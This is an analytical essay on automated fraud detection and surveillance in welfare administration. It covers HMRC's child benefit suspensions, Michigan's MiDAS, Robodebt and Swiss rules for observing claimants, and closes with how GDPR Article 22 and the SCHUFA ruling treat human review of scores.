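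HMRC's equality assessment, written before the rollout, predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants. Afterwards HMRC could not say how long it had taken on average to restore a payment. It had finished 93 percent of the eligible cases by the end of December, so roughly 1,000 entitled families waited into the new year for a decision. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and many may not have tried, so the small sum may not show, as HMRC says it does, that few were badly affected.

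### The repairs of March 2026

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different order of steps. Staff now check payroll records before contacting anyone. The family then gets a letter and has at least a month to reply, and HMRC suspends the payment only if the family doesn't reply. After a suspension, the family has another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim.

The match now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel crossings. HMRC also removes claims for children born after the absence and claims by people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and the first form has at most 15 questions. It capped new enquiries at 50 a week, with a separate team checking how staff handled every case, and raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April.

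These changes deal with most of what went wrong, and the month's notice probably helps more than the payroll check. According to The Detail, most cases involve people who are self-employed or on benefits, and payroll records do not cover them. The letter is their main protection, and it works only if it arrives and they can answer it. Advice groups told HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive.

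The slow restart also doesn't show whether the process will work on a larger scale, which is the hardest question. HMRC put off about 14,700 matches when it halted the first rollout, and at 100 a week it would need almost three years to work through them. It plans to increase the weekly number and bring in experienced compliance officers as it does so. The first rollout ran into trouble at the same stage, when HMRC expanded a process that had worked on a small scale but no longer had the staff it was designed for.

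### Michigan's fraud findings

Unlike HMRC's software, which only supplied names, Michigan's MiDAS issued findings of fraud. The state's unemployment agency launched the system in October 2013. Charette reports in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim was to save on the wages of more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff. Until August 2015, the system could detect a discrepancy, send the claimant a notice and record fraud without any employee reading the file. The penalty was four times the sum in question, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and the amount the agency took in rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

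Many of the errors came from averaging wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed unemployment benefit by the week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a roofer earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, was laid off, and claimed benefit for the other seven. Averaging would assign him $600 in wages every week, including the seven in which he earned nothing, so he would seem to have hidden wages. The US Department of Labor later told the agency to stop averaging wages this way.

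The state reviewed its fraud findings in stages, and the published error rates come from different stages. By December 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93 percent of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The computer had decided those cases alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part and reversed 47.5 percent of the first 14,454, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

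*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, August 2017) gives the final totals. The state reversed 85 percent of 40,195 computer-decided findings and 44 percent of 22,589 findings that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. Both rates were lower than in the early batches because the state reversed a smaller share of the cases it reviewed later. If the final groups include the early batches, the state reversed about 75 percent of the remaining computer-decided findings and about 38 percent of the remaining findings with staff involvement. These figures are approximate because the staff group shrank from about 28,000 cases in May to 22,589 in August, so the agency seems to have reclassified some cases.

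The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure the benefit of having a person look at the case, mainly because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. The computer referred some cases to investigators and settled others itself, and the ones it referred may have differed from the start, for example because the claimant had replied to the notice. The review also covered only cases that had ended in a penalty, so it left out flags that investigators examined and dropped, which is where they are most useful. The totals also exclude 4,955 cases that people had already appealed.

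A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been paid correctly. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In the batch with staff involvement, it found no overpayment in only 5 percent of reversals. But the agency was judging its own work, and an overpayment caused by a misread form is not fraud, which carried a fourfold penalty.

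The same batch shows that a person's involvement can do little to prevent errors. Wage averaging was the reason for 72 percent of its reversals, so investigators had relied on the same faulty arithmetic as the computer. Another 15 percent happened because staff reached the claimant this time and learned something new, though someone could have made that call before the original finding.

Only staff have decided fraud cases in Michigan since August 2015. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement under which the state stopped collecting money on earlier fraud findings until staff had reviewed and affirmed each one (Associated Press, 2017). By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

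### Robodebt and the Australian cancellations

Australia wrongly averaged people's income over a whole year under the scheme later known as Robodebt. The government compared the annual income in tax records with what people had told the benefits agency each fortnight. Where it had no better information, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no job.

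People then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. Charette reports that more than 20 percent of the early notices were wrong or greatly overstated what the person owed. That probably understates the problem, because the government conceded in court in 2019 that averaged income alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm.

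A smaller Australian case went wrong even though an official checked each file. Job seekers must attend appointments and apply for jobs, and those who repeatedly fail to do so can lose their benefit for at least four weeks and have to apply again. Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for the last failure had to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official could spare someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon.

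The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody had updated the software after the wording of the law changed. When an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment immediately, without anyone considering whether cancellation was the right response. The employment department's policy team had assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy team understood the new wording.

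The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but 16 percent of the people using the employment service. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people about A$873,000 in total. The department wanted to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly, which meant guessing at decisions that no official had made. The Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable, partly because people had to find evidence of their circumstances from up to three years earlier.

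The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) has promised to add human decision-makers to the process and have them consider factors such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), penalties that reduce or cancel payments will stay paused until the department can show that the process is lawful.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

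South Africa used automated checks to decide who could receive a benefit. Its Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. Rules from April 2022 made applications online-only and had software check each applicant against bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though this doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The groups that sued the government put the databases' error rate at 33 percent and say that officials rejected 99 percent of appeals, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. In January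 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled three months later, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

### Simple rules, different faults

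None of the faults investigators found in these cases required a trained model. HMRC relied on a 12-week rule, Michigan and Robodebt divided one number by another, and the Australian cancellations followed from a single entry on a screen. An official could have explained any of these rules to a claimant in one sentence, unlike Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. Safeguards that apply only to machine learning would therefore miss some of the worst known cases.

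In most of these cases, the agency treated a record of something close to the legal condition as the condition itself. Agencies took a flight booking as proof of living abroad, a quarter's pay as proof of a week's pay, and a bank deposit as proof of income. One more record or a phone call would often have exposed the difference. In the Australian cancellations, however, the facts on file may have been correct, and more data would not have helped. Someone had to decide whether the penalty was deserved, but the software included no step for that decision.

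Some faults also took much longer to discover than others. HMRC reacted within about ten weeks because it had stopped thousands of payments at once and the families phoned. The Australian fault affected about 36 people a month and lasted 27 months, and quality checks at both agencies involved missed it. A fault that affects many people isn't always corrected quickly, though. In Michigan, lawyers noticed a surge of appeals soon after the launch, but the agency defended its system for most of two years while penalties continued.

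## Who should order surveillance and decide how long it lasts

Starting, extending and ending surveillance are separate decisions, and an agency can give each to a different person. Whoever starts it has to judge whether the suspicion is strong enough and whether a less intrusive check would be enough. Whoever extends it already knows the results of the first days. Ending it mostly requires someone willing to accept that the suspicion was wrong or that more surveillance won't settle it.

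An agency could leave these decisions to the caseworker who knows the file, a senior official who has not worked on it, an independent authority such as a judge, or a fixed legal rule.

### Four possible decision-makers

The caseworker usually knows the most about the claimant. After two years on a case, for example, a caseworker may know that the second name on the letterbox belongs to a husband who has died. Caseworkers can also order surveillance the same afternoon and end it as soon as they find an innocent explanation. But the caseworker has often formed the suspicion too, and people who have spent weeks building a case tend to read new facts as support for it. Two caseworkers in the same office may also require different amounts of evidence, so whether investigators follow a claimant can depend on which caseworker has the file.

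A senior official sees requests from many caseworkers and can hold them all to a similar standard. They also have less invested in any one suspicion. But they mostly see what the caseworker chose to put in the request, so a one-sided summary may get through. Unlike a judge, they also answer for the agency's savings targets.

A judge can refuse a surveillance request without falling out with a colleague. But the judge normally hears only the agency's side, because telling the claimant about the request would spoil the surveillance. A court also needs days to decide what a manager can decide in an hour. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the judge's approval adds, because if judges approve nearly every request, agencies may be sending only strong ones, or judges may be approving whatever they receive.

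A fixed rule treats everyone alike, and people can read it in advance. It works well for ending surveillance, since a 30-day limit applies however sure the investigator feels, but it is a poor way to start it. If a risk score above a certain level automatically triggered surveillance, seven in ten of the people followed would be honest, given the 30 percent precision in the invented caseload.

The best arrangement therefore probably combines all four. The caseworker proposes surveillance, someone else approves it, a judge also approves the most intrusive methods, and a rule sets the latest date on which it must end. The caseworker should still be free to stop earlier without approval. Starting should require more people than stopping because an agency that stops too soon can reopen the case when new evidence appears, but it can't undo weeks of filming someone. Swiss social insurance law,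 written after Switzerland lost a case at the European Court of Human Rights, comes close to this arrangement.

### What the Strasbourg court found missing

In 1995 a motorcycle hit Savjeta Vukota-Bojić, a hairdresser who lived near Zurich. Doctors disagreed for the next ten years about whether she could work. At the end of 2005 a Zurich court accepted that the accident had caused her health problems and told her accident insurer to decide on her benefits. The insurer asked her to undergo another assessment, and she refused. It then warned her in writing about the consequences but didn't mention covert monitoring. In October 2006 private investigators followed and filmed her on four days over a 23-day period, for several hours each time. She seems to have noticed them on the last day.

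The footage showed her walking her dog, driving long distances and carrying groceries. Several earlier experts had considered her completely unable to work, but a neurologist who worked from the medical files and the footage put her incapacity for work at 10 percent, and the insurer set her pension accordingly.

In *Vukota-Bojić v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that an insurer's surveillance of a claimant had violated her right to respect for private life. The insurer was a private company, but the judges treated it as a public authority because it ran a compulsory state scheme. The Swiss government pointed out that the investigators had filmed only what anyone in the street could see, but the judges found an interference with her private life because professionals had followed her systematically, stored the footage and used it to reassess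 her benefits.

The judges found that Swiss law did not regulate such surveillance clearly enough, so they did not decide whether the insurer had good enough reasons to watch her. Claimants had to provide information and insurers could investigate, but no provision covered who could authorise or supervise secret surveillance, how long it could last or how a court could review it. Insurers therefore had "a wide discretion" over when to watch people and for how long. The law also did not specify who could see the footage or when the insurer had to destroy it.

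Judge Dedov dissented because nobody had shown any abuse in this case. The medical reports contradicted each other, Vukota-Bojić had refused an assessment, and she had been able to challenge the footage in court afterwards. That is a reasonable description of her case, but his argument depends on review after the surveillance, which only helps claimants who learn they were watched. Those whom investigators follow and clear may never find out.

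The judgment does not require a judge to approve surveillance in advance, and the court unanimously found that using the footage as evidence had not made her trial unfair. In the later case of *Mehmedovic v. Switzerland*, the same court found no violation where an insurer had filmed a man in public places after he gave contradictory evidence about his injury, according to PILA's *ECtHR deems surveillance of man by insurance company not an interference* (2019). That case concerned a private compensation claim, so it is a weaker guide for agencies that run a state scheme.

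### Article 43a, step by step

Swiss accident insurers stopped observing people after the ruling. In July 2017 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court applied it to disability insurance as well. According to the Swiss federal government, the disability offices then had to end even the surveillance already under way. Parliament passed new rules in March 2018, and 64.7 percent of voters backed them in a referendum that November. They took effect in October 2019.

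The central provision is Article 43a, which parliament (the Bundesversammlung) inserted through its *Bundesgesetz über den Allgemeinen Teil des Sozialversicherungsrechts* (2018). It allows covert observation only if there are concrete indications that the person is receiving benefits unlawfully or trying to, and if other inquiries would be hopeless or disproportionately difficult. Under the second condition, an insurer that could settle the matter by phoning an employer should do that instead of using surveillance.

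Only a person with a management function in case handling or benefits may order surveillance. Weibel (2020), in *Observationen im Sozialversicherungsrecht*, traces this wording to members of parliament who feared that the official handling the case might not decide objectively. The government had wanted to reserve the order for top management. Weibel thinks the head of a specialist fraud team should qualify, since a director who never deals with such cases cannot examine a request properly. A directive from the Federal Social Insurance Office (BSV), *Weisung über die Observation in den Sozialversicherungen* (2019), allows only the head of the disability office or benefit fund to give the order in the schemes that BSV supervises.

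Either choice has drawbacks. The leader of a fraud team can recognize weak evidence but deals with suspected fraud every day. The head of an office is more detached but has little practice, because all of Switzerland's disability offices ordered only 31 observations in 2025, little more than one per canton. But with so few requests, the head has time to read each one closely, which makes BSV's stricter rule easier to defend than it would be in a country that approved thousands.

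In practice, according to Weibel, the investigator or caseworker submits a request for surveillance, and the manager checks and approves it. This draws on the caseworker's knowledge but leaves the final decision to the manager. After approval, the caseworker usually stays in contact with the investigators.

Investigators may watch a person only in places open to the public or freely visible from such places. An unscreened balcony can count as visible, but investigators may not watch the inside of a home, even if someone in the street can see through the window. BSV also forbids recording conversations.

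Location tracking needs a court's approval. The insurer has to tell the court its specific aim, who would be affected, why other methods have failed or would fail, and when the tracking would start and end. A single judge decides within five working days, and may add conditions or a time limit. Investigators can then attach a satellite tracker to a vehicle, but not to clothing or luggage, and they may not use drones. Courts approved both requests that insurers made in 2025, but two requests are too few to show how strict the judges are.

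Observation may take place on at most 30 days within six months of the first day. The insurer can extend the six-month period by up to six months if it has sufficient reasons, which BSV requires it to record in detail. The wording does not raise the 30-day limit. It does not name anyone who must approve the extension, so the manager who ordered the surveillance can presumably extend it too.

Before deciding on the benefit, the insurer must tell the person why, how and for how long it watched them. If the observation did not confirm the suspicion, the insurer must put this information in a formal decision and destroy the material once that decision is final, unless the person wants it kept on file. BSV allows the insurer three months to destroy it. The file must still show who ordered the observation, when, and on which indications, so that someone can check the order later without seeing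 the footage.

These protections depend on what counts as observation. Under the directive, an official who looks once at the name on a letterbox is making an ordinary inquiry, but one who walks past the house several evenings to see whether the lights are on is observing and needs an order. Weibel considers this too vague, and would let investigators watch a person for up to six hours, spread over up to six days, before the rules apply. That would be clearer, but it would also allow brief surveillance without a manager's approval, on suspicions still too weak for an order.

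Weibel and BSV also disagree about whether an insurer may use material it gathered by breaking the rules. BSV bars its use, whereas Weibel notes that parliament rejected an explicit ban. BSV's position gives managers a much stronger reason to follow the rules, since an insurer that could use the material anyway would lose little by ignoring them.

Article 43a covers social insurance but not social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people who have no other means. Cantons and municipalities run social assistance under their own laws. A person who moves from a disability pension to social assistance therefore loses the federal limits on surveillance when they have the least money to hire a lawyer.

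### Whether a risk score is a concrete indication

BSV's directive does not define concrete indications, but Weibel collects the court decisions that do. The Federal Supreme Court has listed contradictory behaviour, inconsistencies in a medical examination, exaggeration and faked symptoms, among others. It also accepted Facebook photographs that did not fit a depression severe enough to rule out all work. A Zurich court accepted a web page on which someone with a hand injury described skiing and cycling tours, although the page was years old. In Weibel's view, an unsupported anonymous accusation is not enough even for a preliminary inquiry.

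A risk score alone would probably fail this test. The accepted indications all concern something the claimant did, said or experienced, while a score reflects how often people with similar data had a problem. In this respect, a score is even weaker than an anonymous tip, which may at least mention a building site that someone could visit. Courts have accepted a calculation as an indication when biomechanical estimates of an accident's effects did not match the injuries claimed, but those estimates concerned the claimant's own accident.

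A data match can qualify more easily because it can concern the particular claimant, as when an employer reports wages for a month in which the claimant said they could not work. An official would still have to rule out an error, and the second condition would normally require asking the employer before sending anyone to watch the claimant.

A tested score may well predict fraud better than a web page from years ago, but accuracy is only part of what the condition protects. The claimant can answer the web page by pointing out that they wrote it before the injury, but they have no such answer to a score of 0.91. A court reading the file later also could not tell from that number why the manager chose this person.

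A score can still influence who is put under surveillance, because caseworkers may use it to choose which files to open. Most long files contain some inconsistency, and a caseworker who has seen a high score may go looking for one and call it a concrete indication. A manager can guard against this by asking whether the same inconsistency would have led to a surveillance request if the score had been low.

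### What managers' approval has produced

BSV's *Erhebung im Zusammenhang mit der Bekämpfung des Versicherungsmissbrauchs und den durchgeführten Observationen* (2025) reports that insurers nationwide ordered 41 observations in 2025, nearly all in disability and accident insurance. Caseworkers and others passed 7,556 files in those two schemes to fraud teams that year, so observation was rare. Observation cost 561,000 francs in total, or about 13,700 francs per observation ordered.

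| Files closed by fraud teams in 2025 | Disability insurance | Accident insurance |
|---|---:|---:|
| All files | 1,439 | 2,823 |
| Suspicion confirmed | 340 (24%) | 838 (30%) |
| Files with observation | 53 | 37 |
| Suspicion confirmed | 47 (89%) | 11 (30%) |

In the disability insurance files closed in 2025, fraud teams confirmed the suspicion in 89 percent of those with observation, far more than in the rest. This does not show that observation caused the difference, because managers should be approving it only where the suspicion is already strong. Some of these files also go back to observations from before the Strasbourg ruling, and courts can still overturn some of the decisions. BSV's *Bekämpfung des Versicherungsmissbrauchs in der IV* (2019) counted 100 files with observation for 2018, when the rate was 70 percent.

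The accident insurance figures are less reassuring. Investigators watched 37 people, and fraud teams confirmed the suspicion against only 11 of them, the same rate as in all their files. Either the approvals in that scheme added little, or observation often cleared people whom the insurer had good reason to suspect. The numbers are small, but BSV could usefully ask the accident insurers what their requests contained.

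### How Britain authorises surveillance

British law relies more on reviews and less on a fixed limit. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers "directed surveillance", which is covert watching that is done for a particular investigation and is likely to reveal private information, but doesn't intrude into a home or private vehicle. To authorise it, a designated official must believe it is necessary, for instance to detect crime, and proportionate. Written authorisation lasts three months, and the official can renew it. Under the code of practice, the official also sets dates for reviewing the authorisation and must cancel it once the grounds no longer hold.

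The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, authorises its own surveillance. Since 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval as well as internal authorisation. With a few exceptions, they can use directed surveillance only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison.

| | Swiss social insurance | DWP | Councils in England and Wales |
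|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the start | A manager, plus a judge for location tracking | A designated official | A designated official and a magistrate |
| First period | 30 days of watching within six months | Three months | Three months |
| Extension | Up to six more months, with recorded reasons | Three months at a time, with no fixed maximum | The same, with a magistrate's approval each time |
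| Telling the person afterwards | Required | No general duty | No general duty |

The British rules are better on extensions, at least for councils, because a magistrate looks at the case again. Planned reviews also make an official consider stopping during the surveillance. Swiss investigators have to keep the insurer informed so that it can end the surveillance early, but the rules set no date for deciding whether to do so.

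On the other points, the Swiss rules protect people better. A DWP official can keep renewing an authorisation for as long as the grounds last. Independent inspectors check how public bodies use these powers, and people can complain to a tribunal, but someone who never learns of the surveillance is unlikely to complain. Swiss insurers must inform people they have cleared, which also gives managers a reason to be careful at the start, because they know they will have to explain each mistake to the person it affected.

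### When to stop watching

Suppose a claimant says they cannot work, and an investigator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they have a job. If they do, each day of watching has a 10 percent chance of producing proof, such as film of them working a shift. Assume for the moment that honest claimants never produce such proof, that the claimant does not notice the investigator, and that each day is independent of the others. After n days without proof, the chance that the suspicion is true is

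suspicion = (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.7)

This falls to 13 percent after 10 days, 5 percent after 20 and 2 percent after 30. Each uneventful day is evidence in the claimant's favor, although an investigator may see it as just bad luck.

However, honest people sometimes look suspicious. A claimant with a bad back may carry a suitcase on a good day and spend the next two in bed. If honest conduct looks like proof on 1 percent of days, watching for 30 days gives a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one misleading sign. The table shows what would happen to 100 such claimants, 30 of whom have a job.

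| Days of watching | Working claimants first caught | Honest claimants who first look suspicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1–10 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| 11–20 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 21–30 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

A suspicious scene filmed in the first ten days is about three times as likely to come from a working claimant as from an honest one, but one filmed in the last ten days is more than twice as likely to come from an honest claimant. The scene looks the same on day 25 as on day 5, so whoever assesses it needs to know how many uneventful days came before. Weibel wants observation reports to list the time investigators spent waiting as well as watching, and BSV requires the reports to include anything that supports the claimant. Swiss courts treat footage of a claimant's physical abilities only as a clue until a doctor has assessed it.

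Each extra day of surveillance is also harder to justify on cost. The chance of obtaining proof falls from 3 percent on the first day to 1.3 percent on the eleventh and 0.5 percent on the twenty-first. If a day costs £600 in wages and intrusion, proof would have to be worth £20,000 to justify the first day by itself, £46,000 to justify the eleventh and £121,000 to justify the twenty-first. In this example, 30 days is therefore too long as a target, even if it is sensible as a maximum.

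These probabilities depend heavily on the assumptions. If each day of surveillance has only a 3 percent chance of proving a true suspicion, the suspicion still has a 15 percent chance of being true after 30 uneventful days. That is a better reason to try another method than to keep watching, since surveillance is evidently unlikely to settle the question. Observations from different days are also rarely independent. Watching someone on ten Tuesdays reveals almost nothing about whether they work on Saturdays, and a good spell in a fluctuating illness can produce several misleading observations in one week.

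Extending surveillance is reasonable if investigators have hardly been able to test the suspicion, as with the claimants Weibel mentions who were in hospital, in prison or abroad for much of the period. If investigators have watched a claimant on 20 ordinary days and seen nothing, that is a bad reason to continue. Anyone asking for more time should be able to explain what the next ten days could show that the last ten could not. Someone other than the manager who approved the surveillance should decide on the extension, because that manager would have to admit a mistake to refuse it.

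BSV and Weibel count the 30 days differently. BSV counts every calendar day on which investigators carried out any observation, however short. Weibel counts only days on which they saw the claimant, and would start the six months on the first such day. Weibel's method better reflects how much evidence investigators gather, since a day spent outside an empty house provides little. But it would let them wait outside a claimant's home for months without using up any of the limit, so BSV's method protects the claimant better.

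The legal scholar Ueli Kieser argues that the original order should fix when the observation starts and ends. Weibel objects that investigators have to adapt to the claimant's movements at short notice, and suggests at most a cost ceiling that the insurer could raise as the case develops. Kieser's proposal seems better to me in one important respect, because people set more honest limits before they have spent money on a suspicion.

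 An order could meet Weibel's objection by fixing a number of days instead of calendar dates.

Even a firm limit applies only to one order. If entirely new indications emerge, a Swiss insurer can make a fresh request and get another 30 days. That is reasonable if the evidence really is new, but the manager can check this only if the file shows what the first order relied on.

### Scrutiny without an end date

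Covert observation costs an agency money every day, which gives it a reason to stop. Other measures cost little to continue, and a suspension saves money while it lasts. The British child benefit suspensions, for example, left some entitled families waiting into the new year. An agency could correct this incentive by making payments resume on a set date unless a named official records a reason to continue the suspension.

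Account checks are harder to limit in this way because they do not begin with suspicion of a particular person. Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP send banks an Eligibility Verification Notice, which requires them to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of a broken rule, such as savings above the limit. The checks cover Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance, according to Particle News' *DWP sets 2026 start for pension credit fraud reviews*. Banks do not give the department full statements as part of these checks (IBTimes UK, *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*, 2026).

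That restriction limits what DWP learns about each person, but a claimant can remain subject to the checks for as long as they receive the benefit. No caseworker decides to start checking a particular account, so none can decide when to stop. Parliament has to set the limits for the whole scheme, while officials can decide what happens after a flag. Savings above the limit may be a compensation payment that the rules disregard, so officials should first ask the claimant about them. If DWP acts on such a flag automatically, it must also meet tests in data protection law.

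Targeted Case Reviews are more visible to the claimant. In these reviews, DWP checks whether people are receiving the right amount of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a case identified as at risk may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) published the first empirical study of the scheme, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, based on interviews with 22 claimants who had gone through a review. They expect the scheme to reach millions of people in the coming years. So few interviews can show how a review affects people but not how often reviews go wrong. The York researchers' project report, published in September 2026, is about making the process fairer.

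Each DWP review ends with a decision on the claim, but the department may keep opening new ones indefinitely. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. She attempted suicide during the review, and her doctor warned DWP that she was at risk. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it began another less than three months later. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026 and finished it on 20 May. It opened a third on 12 November, again before six months had passed.

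Later that month, the Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints that DWP has not resolved, found that the department had failed to follow up her requests to speak to its welfare team. On the same day, DWP told her that she would face no more reviews. One case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a fixed rule offers little protection if staff can open a review without the system checking the date of the last one. The reviews ended only after a complaint to an outside body. A caseworker who knew her history and had the power to end them could have done so much earlier.

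DWP is testing a machine-learning model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). The department says that staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. On 9 October, a member of parliament asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation and how the results differed between groups. The department answered on 22 October that it does not use them to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

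Both statements can be true, because a Targeted Case Review is not formally a fraud investigation. Rotterdam's executive drew a similar line between a re-examination and an investigation. But a claimant who has to produce bank statements to keep a benefit may not notice the difference. The answer also contained no figures on how the selection affects different groups.

A model could also make repeated reviews more likely. Nothing suggests that a model selected Jane, but she had a lodger and unusual service charges, and reviewing her case changed neither. A model that treats such features as signs of risk will give the same person a high score after every review, unless its designers make it account for what the last review found.

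## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Benefit agencies often answer criticism of their models by saying that staff make the decisions. Whether that is true matters a lot in European law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Unlike the Swiss law on observation, Article 22 doesn't specify which official must decide.

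### Article 22 in three steps

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, that decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its introductory notes make clear that the term can include a "measure", so it covers more than formal rulings on a claim. Stopping a payment is plainly a decision, and inviting someone to an interview may be one.

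A decision is not solely automated if a person has a real part in it. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data, and the review must be more than a token one. If an official routinely applies whatever the system produces, the decision still counts as solely automated. Britain's regulator gave similar advice, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The European guidelines do not list time as a condition, but a caseworker with two minutes per file can hardly consider all the relevant data.

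By this standard, the British child benefit suspensions of 2025 look solely automated, even though staff entered them by hand. The simplicity of the 12-week rule used for the match doesn't change this, because the guidelines give speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, and the guidelines give the refusal of child or housing benefit as an example. Similarly significant effects are harder to define. Under the guidelines, they depend on whether a decision greatly affects someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Future of Privacy Forum (2022) concluded from the case law that identifying these effects requires analysing several factors case by case.

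If all three answers are yes, the decision is unlawful, whether or not the claimant complains, unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it. Welfare agencies can rarely use the first two exceptions, since a benefit is not a contract and a claimant who needs the money for rent can't freely refuse consent. To suspend benefits automatically, they therefore need a law that allows it. That law must include safeguards such as sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and the claimant's right to human intervention and to challenge the decision. The GDPR's introductory notes mention fraud monitoring as something such a law may cover.

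### How the SCHUFA ruling moved the question

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned a woman down because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the company what data it held about her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

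In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the score itself counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the calculation had already affected the woman significantly. The judges also saw that she might otherwise get no explanation from either company. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her the explanation that Article 22 cases require, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

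Before this ruling, an agency could defend itself by showing that a competent person had taken part in the final decision. Now a claimant can object to the score itself, which no person produced, and the outcome depends on how heavily staff rely on the score.

The judges set no threshold. Following the score in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but an agency whose staff follow 70 percent of its flags can't tell from the judgment whether their review counts as meaningful. The percentage can also mislead. A caseworker who reads each file before seeing the score, and then agrees with 95 percent of the flags, isn't relying on the score, while a colleague who agrees with 70 percent may be following it whenever the file is unclear. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what each would have decided without the score.

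Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's highest administrative court applied it to a single agency, even though the gap arose because one company calculated the score and another used it. An agency that scores its own claimants can explain both steps, so one could also object that the ruling fits welfare agencies badly.

A claimant who can show that a score counts as a decision also gains a right to information about how the score works. Compliance Kit's *Algorithmic Discrimination in Recruiting* (2026) summarises a CJEU ruling of February 2025, under which a company can't refuse this information simply by citing trade secrets.

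### Austria's jobseeker scores

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, started work on AMAS, a model that estimated a jobseeker's chance of being employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. Its inputs were age group, sex, nationality group, education, health limitations, care duties, occupation, work history, the local labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the case. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. People in the low group would have had access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. AMAS did not look for fraud, but it raises the same legal question as a fraud flag, because an official receives a number and makes a decision that affects what the person gets.

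The AMS planned to make counsellors use the model from January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless the AMS had a proper legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but objected that such guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside it could enforce them. It also feared that counsellors with shortened appointments would routinely adopt the score.

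The AMS appealed to the Federal Administrative Court and won in December 2020. The judges relied on the guidelines, which required counsellors to discuss the score with the jobseeker and then decide for themselves. They considered it a separate matter whether counsellors would actually do so, and one they did not have to examine.

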